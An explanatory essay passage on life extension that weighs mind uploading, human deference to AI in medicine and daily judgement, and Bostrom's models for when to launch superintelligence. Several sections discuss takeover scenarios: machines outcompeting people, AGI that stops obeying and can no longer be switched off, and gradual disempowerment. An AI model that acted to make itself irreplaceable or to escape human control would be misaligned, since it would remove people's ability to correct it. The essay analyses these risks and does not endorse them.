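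Andregg argues in his defence that uploading comes in degrees. This would be reasonable if he meant only that models can improve step by step, but by that standard Shiu's 2024 model was already a partial upload. Such a partial upload does not preserve the individual, which matters to anyone interested in survival. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* asks whether the model carries a particular fly's memories, and calls it a generic model if it does not. Shiu's model applies one scaling factor to every connection in the brain, so it would lose anything the original fly had learned by strengthening a connection without adding new ones.

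### Whether an upload would be conscious

If a faithful emulation of a human brain had no experiences, nobody would be there to enjoy the extra years. Chalmers divides the main theories of consciousness into functionalist ones, which hold that any system with the right causal organisation is conscious, and biological ones, which hold that only living tissue can be.

The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known argument against functionalism in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagined a man who speaks no Chinese operating a huge system of water pipes. Each valve stands for a connection in a Chinese speaker's brain, and the man follows instructions that make the pipes produce correct Chinese answers. Searle held that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, although the system copies the pattern of the neurons' firing. He compared such a copy to a simulated storm, which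 doesn't make anyone wet. Functionalists reply that the whole system might understand Chinese even though the man does not, just as no single neuron understands English. Chalmers adds that some properties do carry over into a simulation, since a simulated computer really does compute. Searle's example does not establish whether consciousness is one of these properties.

Chalmers argues for functionalism by imagining a gradual upload:

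1. Each artificial part does exactly what the old part did, so the patient behaves as before and still reports being conscious.
2. The patient's consciousness must either vanish suddenly, fade away or remain.
3. It is very unlikely to vanish suddenly, because a single neuron would then have to make the difference between a full mental life and none.
4. It is unlikely to fade, because the patient would be losing colours or sounds while sincerely believing that nothing had changed.
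5. It therefore probably remains.

A biological theorist can reject the first step by denying that a chip could do everything that matters in a neuron. Searle attacked the fourth step in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), where he imagined a patient who goes blind as the chips go in but hears their own voice announce that they can see a red object. Defenders of the argument reply that if every part works as before, nothing in the brain could be thinking the horrified thoughts that Searle describes. This is a good reply to Searle's version, but it doesn't rule out a patient whose experience fades without any horror. Chalmers finds that case implausible but cannot exclude it.

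An experiment would not show whether consciousness survives uploading. Whether or not it had survived, Moravec's patient would press the button and report that nothing felt different, because the program reproduces the brain's reports. Chalmers expects that people would stop worrying once friends and relatives had gone through partial uploads and seemed normal. He is probably right about how people would react, but their confidence would not be evidence that consciousness had survived.

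The choice of hardware might also matter. The neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch argued in 2015 that consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system affect one another. On their theory, a conventional computer would have almost no consciousness even if it emulated a brain perfectly, but a machine wired like a brain could have it. Someone who moved from such a machine to a cheaper, conventional computer could then lose almost all experience without any change in behaviour.

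### Whether it would be the same person

A conscious upload could still be a different person from the original. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil answered this problem with patternism, the view that a person is a pattern. He compared a person to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream, which can last for years even though the water constantly changes. Because the body also replaces much of its matter, he concluded that a person cannot be a particular collection of atoms.

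The argument shows that survival does not require keeping the same atoms, but not that having the same pattern is enough. Chalmers imagines an identical twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The two have the same organisation and the same kind of experiences, but if someone killed Chalmers, he would die even though his twin was still alive.

Chalmers imagines that technicians upload a man called Dave without harming him. Dave goes back to his job, house and friends, and the computer now contains someone who remembers having them. Most people would say that the man who left the clinic is Dave. If the upload is not Dave in this case, it is hard to see why it would be Dave if the procedure had killed the original.

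Gradual replacement, by contrast, suggests that the person survives. Suppose surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month with a circuit that does the same job. After the first month he is surely still Dave, and the same seems true after each later month, until no brain tissue is left after 100 months. Surgeons could also do all this in hours, minutes or an instant, and the instant version would amount to an ordinary destructive upload. The two arguments reach opposite conclusions, so at least one of their premises must be false.

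| Argument | Premise | Who rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Duplication | An upload made while Dave lives is not Dave | People who think Dave continues as both, either literally or in the way that matters |
| Duplication | If so, it is not Dave when the original dies either | People who think a person continues as whatever is most closely related to them |
| Gradual replacement | Replacing 1 per cent of the brain leaves the same person | People who think survival requires an intact living brain, or that it comes in degrees |
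| Gradual replacement | If every step leaves the same person, so do all the steps together | Almost nobody, since it only says that if A is B and B is C, A is C |
| Speeding up | If gradual replacement preserves Dave, so does instant replacement | People who think the stages in between carry identity across |

If people continue as whatever is most closely related to them, then whether someone survives as an upload oddly depends on what happens to their original body in another room. If survival requires an intact brain, it is hard to explain why people survive the natural death of a few neurons. Chalmers thinks the best reply for those who doubt that people survive uploading is that the intermediate stages of a gradual upload matter, as they seem to for a ship whose owners replace it plank by plank. He leans towards thinking that people do survive, but he would hesitate before a destructive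 upload and considers gradual uploading safest.

Kurzweil himself described the duplication problem in 2005. In *How to Create a Mind* (2012), he argued that identity lies in the continuity of the pattern, which can change over time and move from one material to another. This account fits gradual replacement well, but it fits his plan for a digital backup of the mind much less well, because a backup started up after a death does not continue the dead person's stream of thought.

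The British philosopher Derek Parfit questioned whether identity should matter so much. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined a machine that scans a traveller on Earth and builds a replica on Mars. The scan damages the traveller's heart, leaving him a few days to live, while the replica is healthy and remembers his whole life. Parfit argued that people should care instead about psychological continuity, the chain of memories, intentions and character that links someone to their later self. This chain can lead to two people at once, even though one person cannot be identical to two. He concluded that dying while a replica lives on is about as good as ordinary survival. Many readers find this hard to believe, since the traveller on Earth will never see Mars. Parfit replied that they are looking for a deeper fact about who survives, and that no such fact exists.

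In a 2009 survey of philosophers that Chalmers cites, 38 per cent thought or leaned towards thinking that a person would survive a machine like Parfit's, and 31 per cent that the person would die. When David Bourget and Chalmers repeated the survey in 2020, they asked about uploading directly. About 54 per cent said the person would die and 28 per cent that the person would survive. Kurzweil's optimism is therefore a minority view among the philosophers surveyed, though the question doesn't separate doubts about consciousness from doubts about identity.

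### Schneider's case against merging

Susan Schneider warned in Fortune that people might enhance themselves out of existence. In *Artificial You* (2019), she argues that patternism, the view that a person is a pattern, undermines the merger it is supposed to support, because a large enough change to the pattern ends the person. Kurzweil wants to expand the mind about a millionfold, so he needs to say which changes a pattern can survive, but he has no principled way to do so.

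She also rejects the comparison of the mind to software. A program is abstract, like an equation, and any number of machines can run it at once, whereas a person is a particular thing that exists in one place at a time. Ordinary things also follow a continuous path through space, but an upload appears in a computer that may be miles from the brain, and no part of the brain travels there. If survival requires a continuous path, someone who uploads by scanning dies.

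Chalmers suggests a reply to the first objection. He thinks it reasonable to say that a person survives a complete overhaul of the mind if it happens one component at a time and each stage is psychologically continuous with the one before. Growing up supports this view, since adults have lost nearly all their memories of infancy and gained most of their abilities, and nobody thinks the infant died. But a child's brain develops as part of one living body, so the comparison is weaker once most of the mind runs in the cloud. Schneider's argument does not prove that merging kills the person, and she recommends caution because nobody knows whether it does. This uncertainty is a serious problem for a procedure meant to keep someone alive.

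### What a copy adds to a life

Whether uploading lengthens a life depends on the theory as well as the procedure. The table assumes that the technology works perfectly.

| View | Scan that destroys the brain | Gradual replacement | Backup started after death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only living tissue is conscious | No survival | No survival | No survival |
| A person is a living brain or organism | No survival | No survival | No survival |
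| A person is a continuous process | Probably no survival | Survival | Probably no survival |
| A person continues as the closest successor | Survival | Survival | Survival, without recent memories |
| Psychological continuity is what matters (Parfit) | As good as survival | As good as survival | Nearly as good, without recent memories |

The last column matters most for very long lives. Gradual replacement might carry a person safely into a computer, but a backup is still a copy. Someone who thinks a person can survive only gradual replacement could not count on backups to save them from a fire. They would have to keep one process running without a fatal accident and move it to new hardware piece by piece. They might still outlive everyone with an ordinary body, but the million-year figure for three copies would not apply to them.

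Doubts about identity also affect when someone should upload. If the pessimists are right that the person does not survive, a 45-year-old man who chose a destructive scan would lose an average of 34 years of life, while a patient with a week to live would lose only that week.

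## Handing decisions to machines

Someone who defers to a machine keeps their own brain and body, so the survivor is clearly the same person. But they give up their say over how they live and how doctors treat them, usually a little at a time.

### How deference develops

In one hypothetical case, a hospital buys a program that suggests which drugs to prescribe. At first the doctors compare each suggestion with their own judgement. After a few years the program's choices have mostly turned out better, so they stop comparing. They get out of practice, and the hospital hires fewer specialists and trains new staff to work with the program. To return to human judgement, the hospital would have to rebuild lost skills, and patients would get worse treatment in the meantime.

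Nobody in this hospital has to be lazy or foolish. Checking a machine's answer is worth the trouble only if

e × d × L > c

where e is the share of answers that are wrong, d is the chance that the checker spots an error, L is the cost of an error that nobody spots, and c is the cost of a check. Suppose that a check takes five minutes and an error wastes three hours.

| Situation | Wrong answers | Errors a checker spots | Average time a check saves | Worth five minutes? |
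|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machine is new | 10 per cent | 50 per cent | 9 minutes | Yes |
| The machine has improved | 1 per cent | 50 per cent | 0.9 minutes | No |
| The machine gets worse after skills have faded | 10 per cent | 10 per cent | 1.8 minutes | No |

In the last case, the machine is as unreliable as it was when new, but checking it is no longer worthwhile because people have lost the ability to spot its errors. Since nobody is checking, they may not notice if the machine gets worse.

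People's consent also weakens along the way.

| Step | What changes | How real the consent is |
|---|---|---|
| A machine gives advice | People have another opinion to consider | Real, because they can compare and refuse |
| The advice proves better | People have a reason to follow it | Real, if they can see the machine's record |
| People stop checking | They approve of the machine in general but not of each decision | Partial, because they don't know what they are agreeing to |
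| Skills and institutions adapt | Schools, employers and hospitals plan around the machine | Weak, because this binds people who never chose it |
| Taking decisions back becomes costly | Refusing means worse care, or none | Mostly a formality |

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) applies similar reasoning to AGI. Even if such systems began as obedient tools, they would make more and more of society's decisions and become harder and harder to replace if they stopped obeying.

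### Moravec's retirement and Minsky's heirs

Moravec expected robots to take over the economy and support people in a long retirement. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he predicted robots with the competence of reptiles within the decade and robots that learn like mammals over the following half century. His book *Robot* (1999) describes what might happen to people once robots can do all the work, in a passage that the computer scientist Bill Joy quotes in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000).

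Moravec thought that robots would wipe people out in a completely free market. He compared this to the rise of the Panama isthmus, which joined the Americas and let northern mammals wipe out almost all of South America's marsupials within a few thousand years. Robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. But he argued that governments could use taxes to support people "in high style on the fruits of robot labor". He also proposed laws requiring the robot industries to be "nice".

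In this scenario, people who no longer do useful work would depend entirely on continued payments. Moravec thought these might last "perhaps for a long while", and according to Joy he expected robots to succeed humans eventually. Someone who hopes to reach 1,000 would need the payments to last far longer than someone who hopes to reach 100. If the payments had a 1 per cent chance of ending in any year, they would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century and less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting five centuries. Even at 0.1 per cent a year, they would have only a 61 per cent chance of lasting five centuries.

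In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994), the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky answered yes, "but they will be our children". He thought human intelligence had reached a plateau, and people were so bad at making important decisions that they left them to chance whenever they could. Medicine had failed to raise the maximum human lifespan. He expected people to replace their organs and eventually use nanotechnology to replace their whole brains, after which they could choose how long to live. He saw no sense in dividing the future into "us" and "them".

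Minsky's heirs include both people who have replaced their own brains part by part and "mind-children", new minds that people would build. The difference matters to anyone who wants to survive. People who replaced their brains might live on, though the doubts about identity that uploading raises apply to them too. Mind-children would inherit the world as ordinary children do, and their parents would still die. Minsky suggested that mind-children could think a million times faster than people, so half a minute would seem to them like a year. At that speed, nobody with an ordinary brain could supervise them closely.

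When Minsky tried out his ideas about living longer on several audiences, at least three quarters of the people seemed to feel that human lives were already too long. If a whole society handed its decisions to machines in order to live longer, it would impose that choice on many people who did not want longer lives.

### Kaczynski, Kurzweil and Joy

Kurzweil himself popularized one of the best-known arguments against deferring to machines. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he quoted a long passage about a society in which machines do everything better than people. Readers learned only after turning the page that it was written by Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and wounded many others.

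Kaczynski thought that people would let machines make more decisions simply because the results were better. He did not expect people to surrender power deliberately or machines to seize it. Society would then become too complicated for anyone to run without the machines, and people would depend on them so heavily that "turning them off would amount to suicide". He also considered that people might keep control, in which case a small elite would command the machines and no longer need everyone else. The elite might kill the rest, let their numbers dwindle or look after them like "domestic animals". This last outcome resembles the retirement Moravec described, but Kaczynski hated it.

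Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had read the passage in an advance copy that Kurzweil gave him in 1998. He called Kaczynski's crimes murderous and criminally insane, but saw some merit in the reasoning and felt he had to confront it. He raised it with his friend Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer, who replied that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Kurzweil's book also quoted Hillis as saying, "if I can be 200 with a body of silicon, I'll take it." Hillis was probably right that people would adapt, but this hardly answers Kaczynski, who argued that people would get used to each step and end up in a situation they had never chosen.

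Besides dependence on machines, Joy's article warned that robots, engineered organisms and nanobots could copy themselves, so a small group with the right knowledge might cause destruction on a scale that once required a state. He called for scientists to give up research on such technologies, a step he termed "relinquishment". Kurzweil (2000) replied in *Promise and Peril* that these developments were inevitable and that society should manage them through ethical guidelines and responsible oversight.

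Guidelines and oversight are a reasonable response to the threat of runaway nanobots, because inspectors can look for dangerous experiments. They offer much less protection against the drift Kaczynski described, in which people come to depend on machines without any dangerous experiment. Each decision to rely on a machine could pass an ethical review because it would improve the result.

### Bryan Johnson's algorithm

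The American entrepreneur Bryan Johnson already defers to what he calls an algorithm in the hope of living longer. He made his fortune by selling the payments company Braintree to PayPal in 2013, and later founded Kernel, which makes devices that record brain activity. In 2021 he began a health programme called Blueprint, on which he has reportedly spent about $2 million a year. He and a team of doctors compare published research with his regular blood tests, organ scans, DNA-based tests of ageing, and sleep and heart-rate data. They use the results to set rules for what he eats, which pills he takes, how he exercises and when he goes to bed. Johnson used to struggle with overeating at night, and he jokes that "Evening Bryan" is no longer allowed to choose food. He says the algorithm takes better care of him than he could himself.

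Johnson has given up less control than this suggests. He chose the algorithm's aim, he employs the people who maintain it, and he can stop whenever he likes. In 2024, he stopped taking the drug rapamycin after almost five years because he suspected it was causing side effects, including skin infections and raised blood sugar. His arrangement is more like a promise to follow a strict diet than obedience to a superior mind. His consent is real because he is still at the early steps of the process.

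Beyond his own programme, he argues that AI will soon surpass people and change life in ways nobody can foresee, so the only sensible goal for now is to avoid dying. His movement, Don't Die, asks people not to destroy themselves, one another or the planet, and to build AI that shares this aim. He has suggested that people alive today may be the first who do not have to die. His measurements of his own body could not confirm this, because it depends on treatments that do not exist.

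Johnson has also said that he ages at 0.64 times the normal rate, or one year every 19 months. This figure comes from a DNA-based marker of ageing, and such markers did not all give the same result in the CALERIE trial. No one knows whether a person with a low score will live proportionately longer.

Someone who experiments only on himself will struggle to show that a programme works. Johnson follows dozens of rules at once, so he can't tell which ones helped. He also can't know how he would have aged without them. If he tested 100 markers and nothing had really changed, about five would still appear to have changed by the usual statistical standard. His survival will be weak evidence for decades, because an American man of his age, 49, has a better than 90 per cent chance of living another ten years anyway.

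He can learn more about effects that appear quickly and wear off. For example, he could test whether a sleeping pill helps him sleep by alternating it with a placebo over many weeks, without knowing which he was taking. He can also notice harms early, as he believes he did with rapamycin. These results are useful for his own health, but they cannot show that an algorithm extends life.

### What happens to doctors who use AI

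Doctors have good reasons to accept help from machines. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviews a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening with almost 106,000 participants. AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the work of reading scans by 44 per cent. In a trial of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, doctors using AI found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 54.8 per cent of patients, compared with 40.4 per cent without AI.

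In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined how doctors who had become used to AI help performed without it. They compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI, some before their clinics introduced it and some afterwards. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after. HMP Global Learning Network gives the 95 per cent confidence interval for this fall of 6 percentage points as 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

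AI may not have caused the whole decline. In *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (Science Media Centre España, 2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, warned that other factors might have influenced the result. The clinics performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first, and hurried doctors may miss more. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, which could have separated the effect of AI from that of the heavier workload.

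A larger Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. With AI, the less experienced doctors found at least one polyp (a growth) of 5 millimetres or more in 39.5 per cent of examinations, up from 31.9 per cent before, while the experienced doctors did not improve significantly.

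| | Poland | Norway, less experienced doctors | Norway, experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of doctors | 19 | 7 | 6 |
| What they had to find | An adenoma | A polyp of at least 5 mm | A polyp of at least 5 mm |
| Success before AI | 28.4 per cent | 31.9 per cent | 28.3 per cent |
| Success without AI afterwards | 22.4 per cent | 36.3 per cent | 27.2 per cent |
| Odds ratio, after against before | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

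An odds ratio below 1 means that doctors found less afterwards, and the brackets give the 95 per cent confidence interval. The best estimate from Poland lies just outside both Norwegian intervals, so the Norwegian doctors' detection probably did not fall that far, though a smaller fall is possible. The Norwegian trial also excluded polyps under 5 millimetres. AI helps doctors find many small growths, so the trial could have missed a decline in their ability to find them. Three of the trial's less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

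Training with AI may even improve doctors' skills. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of six doctors, found that those who had trained with AI performed better in their later work, but the sample is too small to settle the matter. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on another study, also calls that study's results reassuring. The evidence from colonoscopy shows that doctors could lose skills by deferring to AI, but not that they usually do.

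It is unclear whether doctors improve an AI's diagnoses by checking them. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, doctors who could consult the AI model GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on written cases, doctors without it scored 74 per cent, and GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The doctors who had GPT-4 would have done better on those cases if they had deferred to it more. But in other studies, doctors did much worse when the AI was wrong, even if they had been trained to use AI. Doctors seem to reject some good advice and accept some bad advice, so requiring a human to approve every decision offers only limited protection.

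Hospitals can also keep using a poor system without realising it. Sánchez cites a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Independent researchers found that, given one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, it would rate the first as the greater risk only 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

### Ceding judgement to chatbots

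Outside medicine, people have begun to accept chatbots' answers with very little thought, which Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave call "cognitive surrender". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes three experiments they ran with 1,372 people, who had to solve puzzles with a tempting but wrong answer. Some could consult an AI assistant, and the researchers secretly varied whether its advice was right. Good advice made people more accurate, but bad advice left them less accurate than people who had no assistant. Consulting the assistant also made people more confident, even when it had led them to a wrong answer.

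That last result is especially worrying because people who feel sure of an answer have no reason to check it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found a related effect even when the advice was wrong and people stood to gain from being accurate.

Unlike ordinary reliance on tools, surrender means handing over the reasoning, as someone does by copying a chatbot's solution. Someone who uses a calculator hands over only the arithmetic and still decides what to calculate. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses this difference to explain why students who used generative AI spent less time on maths problems and learned less from them, although calculators and search engines had caused no such decline.

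People lose little by getting a puzzle wrong, and they might take more care over a decision about surgery. But the experiments show that the third step, in which people stop checking, can happen within a single session, not only after they have come to trust a machine over many years.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed theory of the drift Kaczynski described. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose control of society even if no AI system ever rebelled or sought power. They point out that institutions serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. They think the second reason matters more, and that its importance is easy to miss because institutions have always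 needed people.

| System | Why it needs people now | The sensible handover | What people lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Wages make up about 60 per cent of US output, and consumer spending about 70 per cent | Firms use AI that is cheaper and faster than staff | Income, and with it the power to strike and to shape what firms produce |
| Culture | Ideas need human hosts, so a community that adopts ruinous ones tends to fail and take them with it | People let AI write, select and pass on what they read and watch | A natural limit on harmful ideas |
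| State | Governments need taxes, officials and soldiers, who can refuse orders | AI firms pay the taxes, while AI does the policing and drafts the laws | The leverage that comes from refusing to cooperate |

Each handover makes sense to whoever carries it out. A company that insists on slow human approval will lose customers to one that does not, and a country that keeps people in charge of its defences may fall behind a rival. People who see the danger can refuse to take part, but competition tends to replace them with people who don't see it or don't mind it.

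The obvious remedy is to use one system to correct another. Moravec, for example, proposed that the state tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would only move the problem, because citizens would depend on the state for their living while the state would no longer depend on their work or taxes. They compare this to countries that live on oil revenue, where governments often have less need to listen to their people.

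They also distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people become richer and have excellent services but lose their influence over where society is going, which is compatible with very long and healthy lives. In absolute disempowerment, AI industries outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people can no longer meet their basic needs, as in Moravec's free market. Relative disempowerment could become absolute, and people who had already lost their influence would have no good way to prevent it.

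Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the economy AI controls, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue, and building AI delegates that argue for people's interests. They expect limits on AI to be stopgaps, because anyone who evades them gains an advantage. They say nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

### Objections to the theory

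Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the theory treats technology as a force that pushes society along. In his view, the theory includes feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down, even though real societies argue, organise and fight back. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door, which people can decide not to walk through. He also thinks that fear of advanced AI could cause major conflict before the technology arrives, so people are unlikely to lose power smoothly.

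Jedlička's objection to the word "gradual" is a good one, and history gives it some support, since workers won many of their rights through conflict. It is less fair to say that Kulveit and colleagues overlook resistance, because they explain at length why it might fail. Workers could win concessions because employers needed them. If machines could do the work just as well, a strike would put little pressure on anyone. Jedlička shows that people may resist, but they would have to do so while they still had something to withhold, such as their labor.

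Another objection is that people could own the machines. A pensioner with shares in AI companies would not need wages, and shareholders can vote. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocracy, which owned most of the wealth at the start of the Industrial Revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs. The comparison supports only part of their case, because many aristocratic families stayed comfortable for generations after losing power, which is much closer to relative than to absolute disempowerment.

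The comparison with oil states has exceptions too. Norway was already a democracy when it discovered its oil, and it has remained one, so a state with strong institutions can depend less on its citizens' taxes without turning against them. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals, courts and army, so its example doesn't show what would happen if a state did not depend on its citizens for anything.

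Perhaps the most hopeful reply is that AI that faithfully served its users would warn them when they were losing control and help them organise. This might work if enough people asked for such help and acted on it together. But a company director who received the warning would still face competitors who ignored theirs, so good advice would not be enough without an agreement that bound everyone.

Longer lives would make it harder to enforce an agreement with AI systems by threatening to switch them off. A society can make that threat against a system that recommends films, but if AI ran the treatments that kept a billion very old people alive, carrying out the threat would kill those people first.

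## Accepting AI risk for the chance of a longer life

If superintelligence could make people live far longer, it might be worth building even at some risk that it would kill everyone. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to calculate how much risk would be acceptable. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette. Without surgery, the patient has perhaps a few months left, and the daily risk of a fatal heart attack keeps rising. The operation could kill the patient at once, but if it succeeded, the patient would gain many more years in better health. Bostrom thinks humanity is in a similar position, because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone else will eventually die too.

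His calculation uses the person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. In the working paper, he calls it "clear" that these people would live longer on average if someone built superintelligence reasonably soon. In the copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, an online forum with many readers who worry about AI, he calls it only "plausible". "Plausible" is the better word, because modest changes to his assumptions change the answer a lot.

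### Launching now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. He assumes that without it the average person has 40 years left, which is roughly the world's life expectancy of 73 minus its median age of a little over 30. If a launch succeeds, people live another 1,400 years on average. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. With x as the probability of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

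(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

The figure of 1,400 years is based on the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, which is 0.05 to 0.08 per cent a year. If the annual risk of dying stays constant at m, the average remaining life is 1/m years, just as it takes six rolls of a die on average to get a one. A risk of 0.07 per cent gives 1/0.0007, or a little over 1,400 years. Half of these people would die within about 970 years, mostly from accidents and other causes unrelated to ageing. Bostrom considers the figure conservative, because superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths too.

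The limit on x falls steeply if the medicine adds fewer years. If success adds only 20 years, people would have 60 years left instead of 40, and x must be below 1 − 40/60, or one third.

Bostrom's general condition also allows life to become better as well as longer:

x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀)

Here m₀ is the yearly risk of death without superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5 per cent), and m₁ is the risk after a successful launch (1/1,400). The value of a year of life is q₀ without superintelligence and q₁ after a successful launch. The condition compares the value of an average remaining life without superintelligence, q₀/m₀, with its value after a successful launch, q₁/m₁.

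| Value of a year after launch, compared with now | Highest acceptable risk if people then have 1,400 years | Highest acceptable risk if they then have 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 97.1 per cent | 33.3 per cent |
| Twice as high | 98.6 per cent | 66.7 per cent |
| Ten times as high | 99.7 per cent | 93.3 per cent |

The model requires both values to be positive, so it contains no outcome worse than death. The possibility of a superintelligence keeping people alive in misery would lower the acceptable risk, and heart surgery carries no comparable danger. Bostrom points out that a badly designed superintelligence might also spare some or all of humanity. In that case people could accept an even higher chance that its goals were wrong, because x is only the chance that it kills them.

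### Launching now or later

A patient can also wait for a better surgeon. In Bostrom's timing model, safety research lowers the risk of a launch by a fixed percentage each year, but people go on dying while they wait. If the risk starts at p₀ and declines at a continuous rate r, the expected years of life from a launch at time t are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t)(1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies the share still alive at time t by the chance that the launch succeeds and by 1,400 years. Setting the slope of E(t) to zero gives the best time to launch:

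t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once.

Suppose a launch today carries a 20 per cent risk and research cuts that risk by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk from 20 to 18 per cent, which saves two people in every hundred on average. But 2.5 in every hundred die during that year, and two of them would have survived an immediate launch. The gain and the loss are almost equal, so the best delay is only about eight months.

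| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5 per cent | 20 per cent | 50 per cent | 80 per cent | 99 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | At once | At once | At once | At once | Never |
| 1 per cent | At once | At once | At once | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10 per cent | At once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50 per cent | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
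| 90 per cent | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

An early launch is best when safety research is either very slow or very fast. If research achieves almost nothing, some people die during the wait and the launch is hardly any safer for the survivors. If it works very quickly, a short wait removes most of the danger. A long delay is best when research is slow enough to need many years but fast enough to make the launch much safer in that time.

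The table also shows that the 97 per cent limit is of little use in deciding what to do. At a starting risk of 80 per cent, launching today beats never launching, but people have only a 20 per cent chance of the long life. If the risk falls by a tenth each year and they wait 13.8 years, about 29 per cent of them die first, but the risk at launch drops to 19 per cent. Their overall chance of reaching the long life rises to about 58 per cent.

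### What a distant year is worth

So far, a year of life in the thirtieth century counts as much as next year. Many people care less about the distant future, and economists represent this with a discount rate, written ρ. In Bostrom's equations, discounting has the same effect as adding ρ to both death rates, so the choice between launching now and never becomes

x < 1 − q₀(m₁ + ρ)/(q₁(m₀ + ρ))

At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, which Bostrom treats as medium, 40 years of life are worth as much as 18 undiscounted years, and 1,400 years are worth only 33. This lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97 to 44 per cent. If life after the launch is twice as good, it rises to 72 per cent.

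Bostrom also considers people who dislike gambling with their lives. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, which suggests that each extra year is worth less to someone who already has many. The table shows how these changes affect the best delay when the starting risk is 50 per cent.

| Yearly fall in risk | No discounting | 3 per cent discounting | Discounting, and life twice as good | The same, with dislike of gambling |
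|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | At once | Never | At once | At once |
| 1 per cent | At once | 29.1 years | At once | 4.4 years |
| 10 per cent | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50 per cent | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |

Discounting usually lengthens the wait before the launch because it reduces the value of the life that follows. But if the new life is much better than the old one, impatient people also want it to begin sooner, and discounting can then shorten the wait. Once life after the launch is very attractive, making it a thousand times better hardly changes the timing, because people mainly want to maximise their chance of reaching it.

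### Pausing just before the launch

Researchers can't yet test the safety of a superintelligence, because none exists. Bostrom expects them to learn fastest once they have AGI to study but have not yet deployed it. He assumes they would then cut the risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, 25 per cent a year for the next year, 5 or 10 per cent a year for the following five years, and 2 per cent a year after that.

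He therefore advises developing AGI quickly, then pausing briefly before using it fully, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one of his cases, AGI is ten years away, the risk that it kills everyone starts at 50 per cent, and safety research before AGI lowers that risk by 5 per cent a year. The best plan would be to build AGI immediately, if that were possible, and pause for 1.3 years. On his assumptions, the launch would still carry a 26 per cent risk. If AGI took the full ten years and the same pause followed, the risk would be about 16 per cent, but 22 per cent of people would have died in the extra decade.

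The length of the pause depends largely on Bostrom's assumptions. In many of his cases, the best pause is exactly 1.3 years, which is when he assumes the fast progress ends. Nobody has measured these rates of progress, and a harder safety problem could need a much longer pause. In another version of the model, researchers run imperfect safety tests, launch sooner if a system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. This is more useful than any fixed date if the people in charge would delay the launch after a failure.

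Bostrom also warns that a badly managed pause could do harm. It might drive research into secret military projects or less cooperative countries, or turn into a permanent ban. Computing power could also build up during the pause, making progress more sudden when work resumed. For these reasons, he says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

### Who would want an early launch

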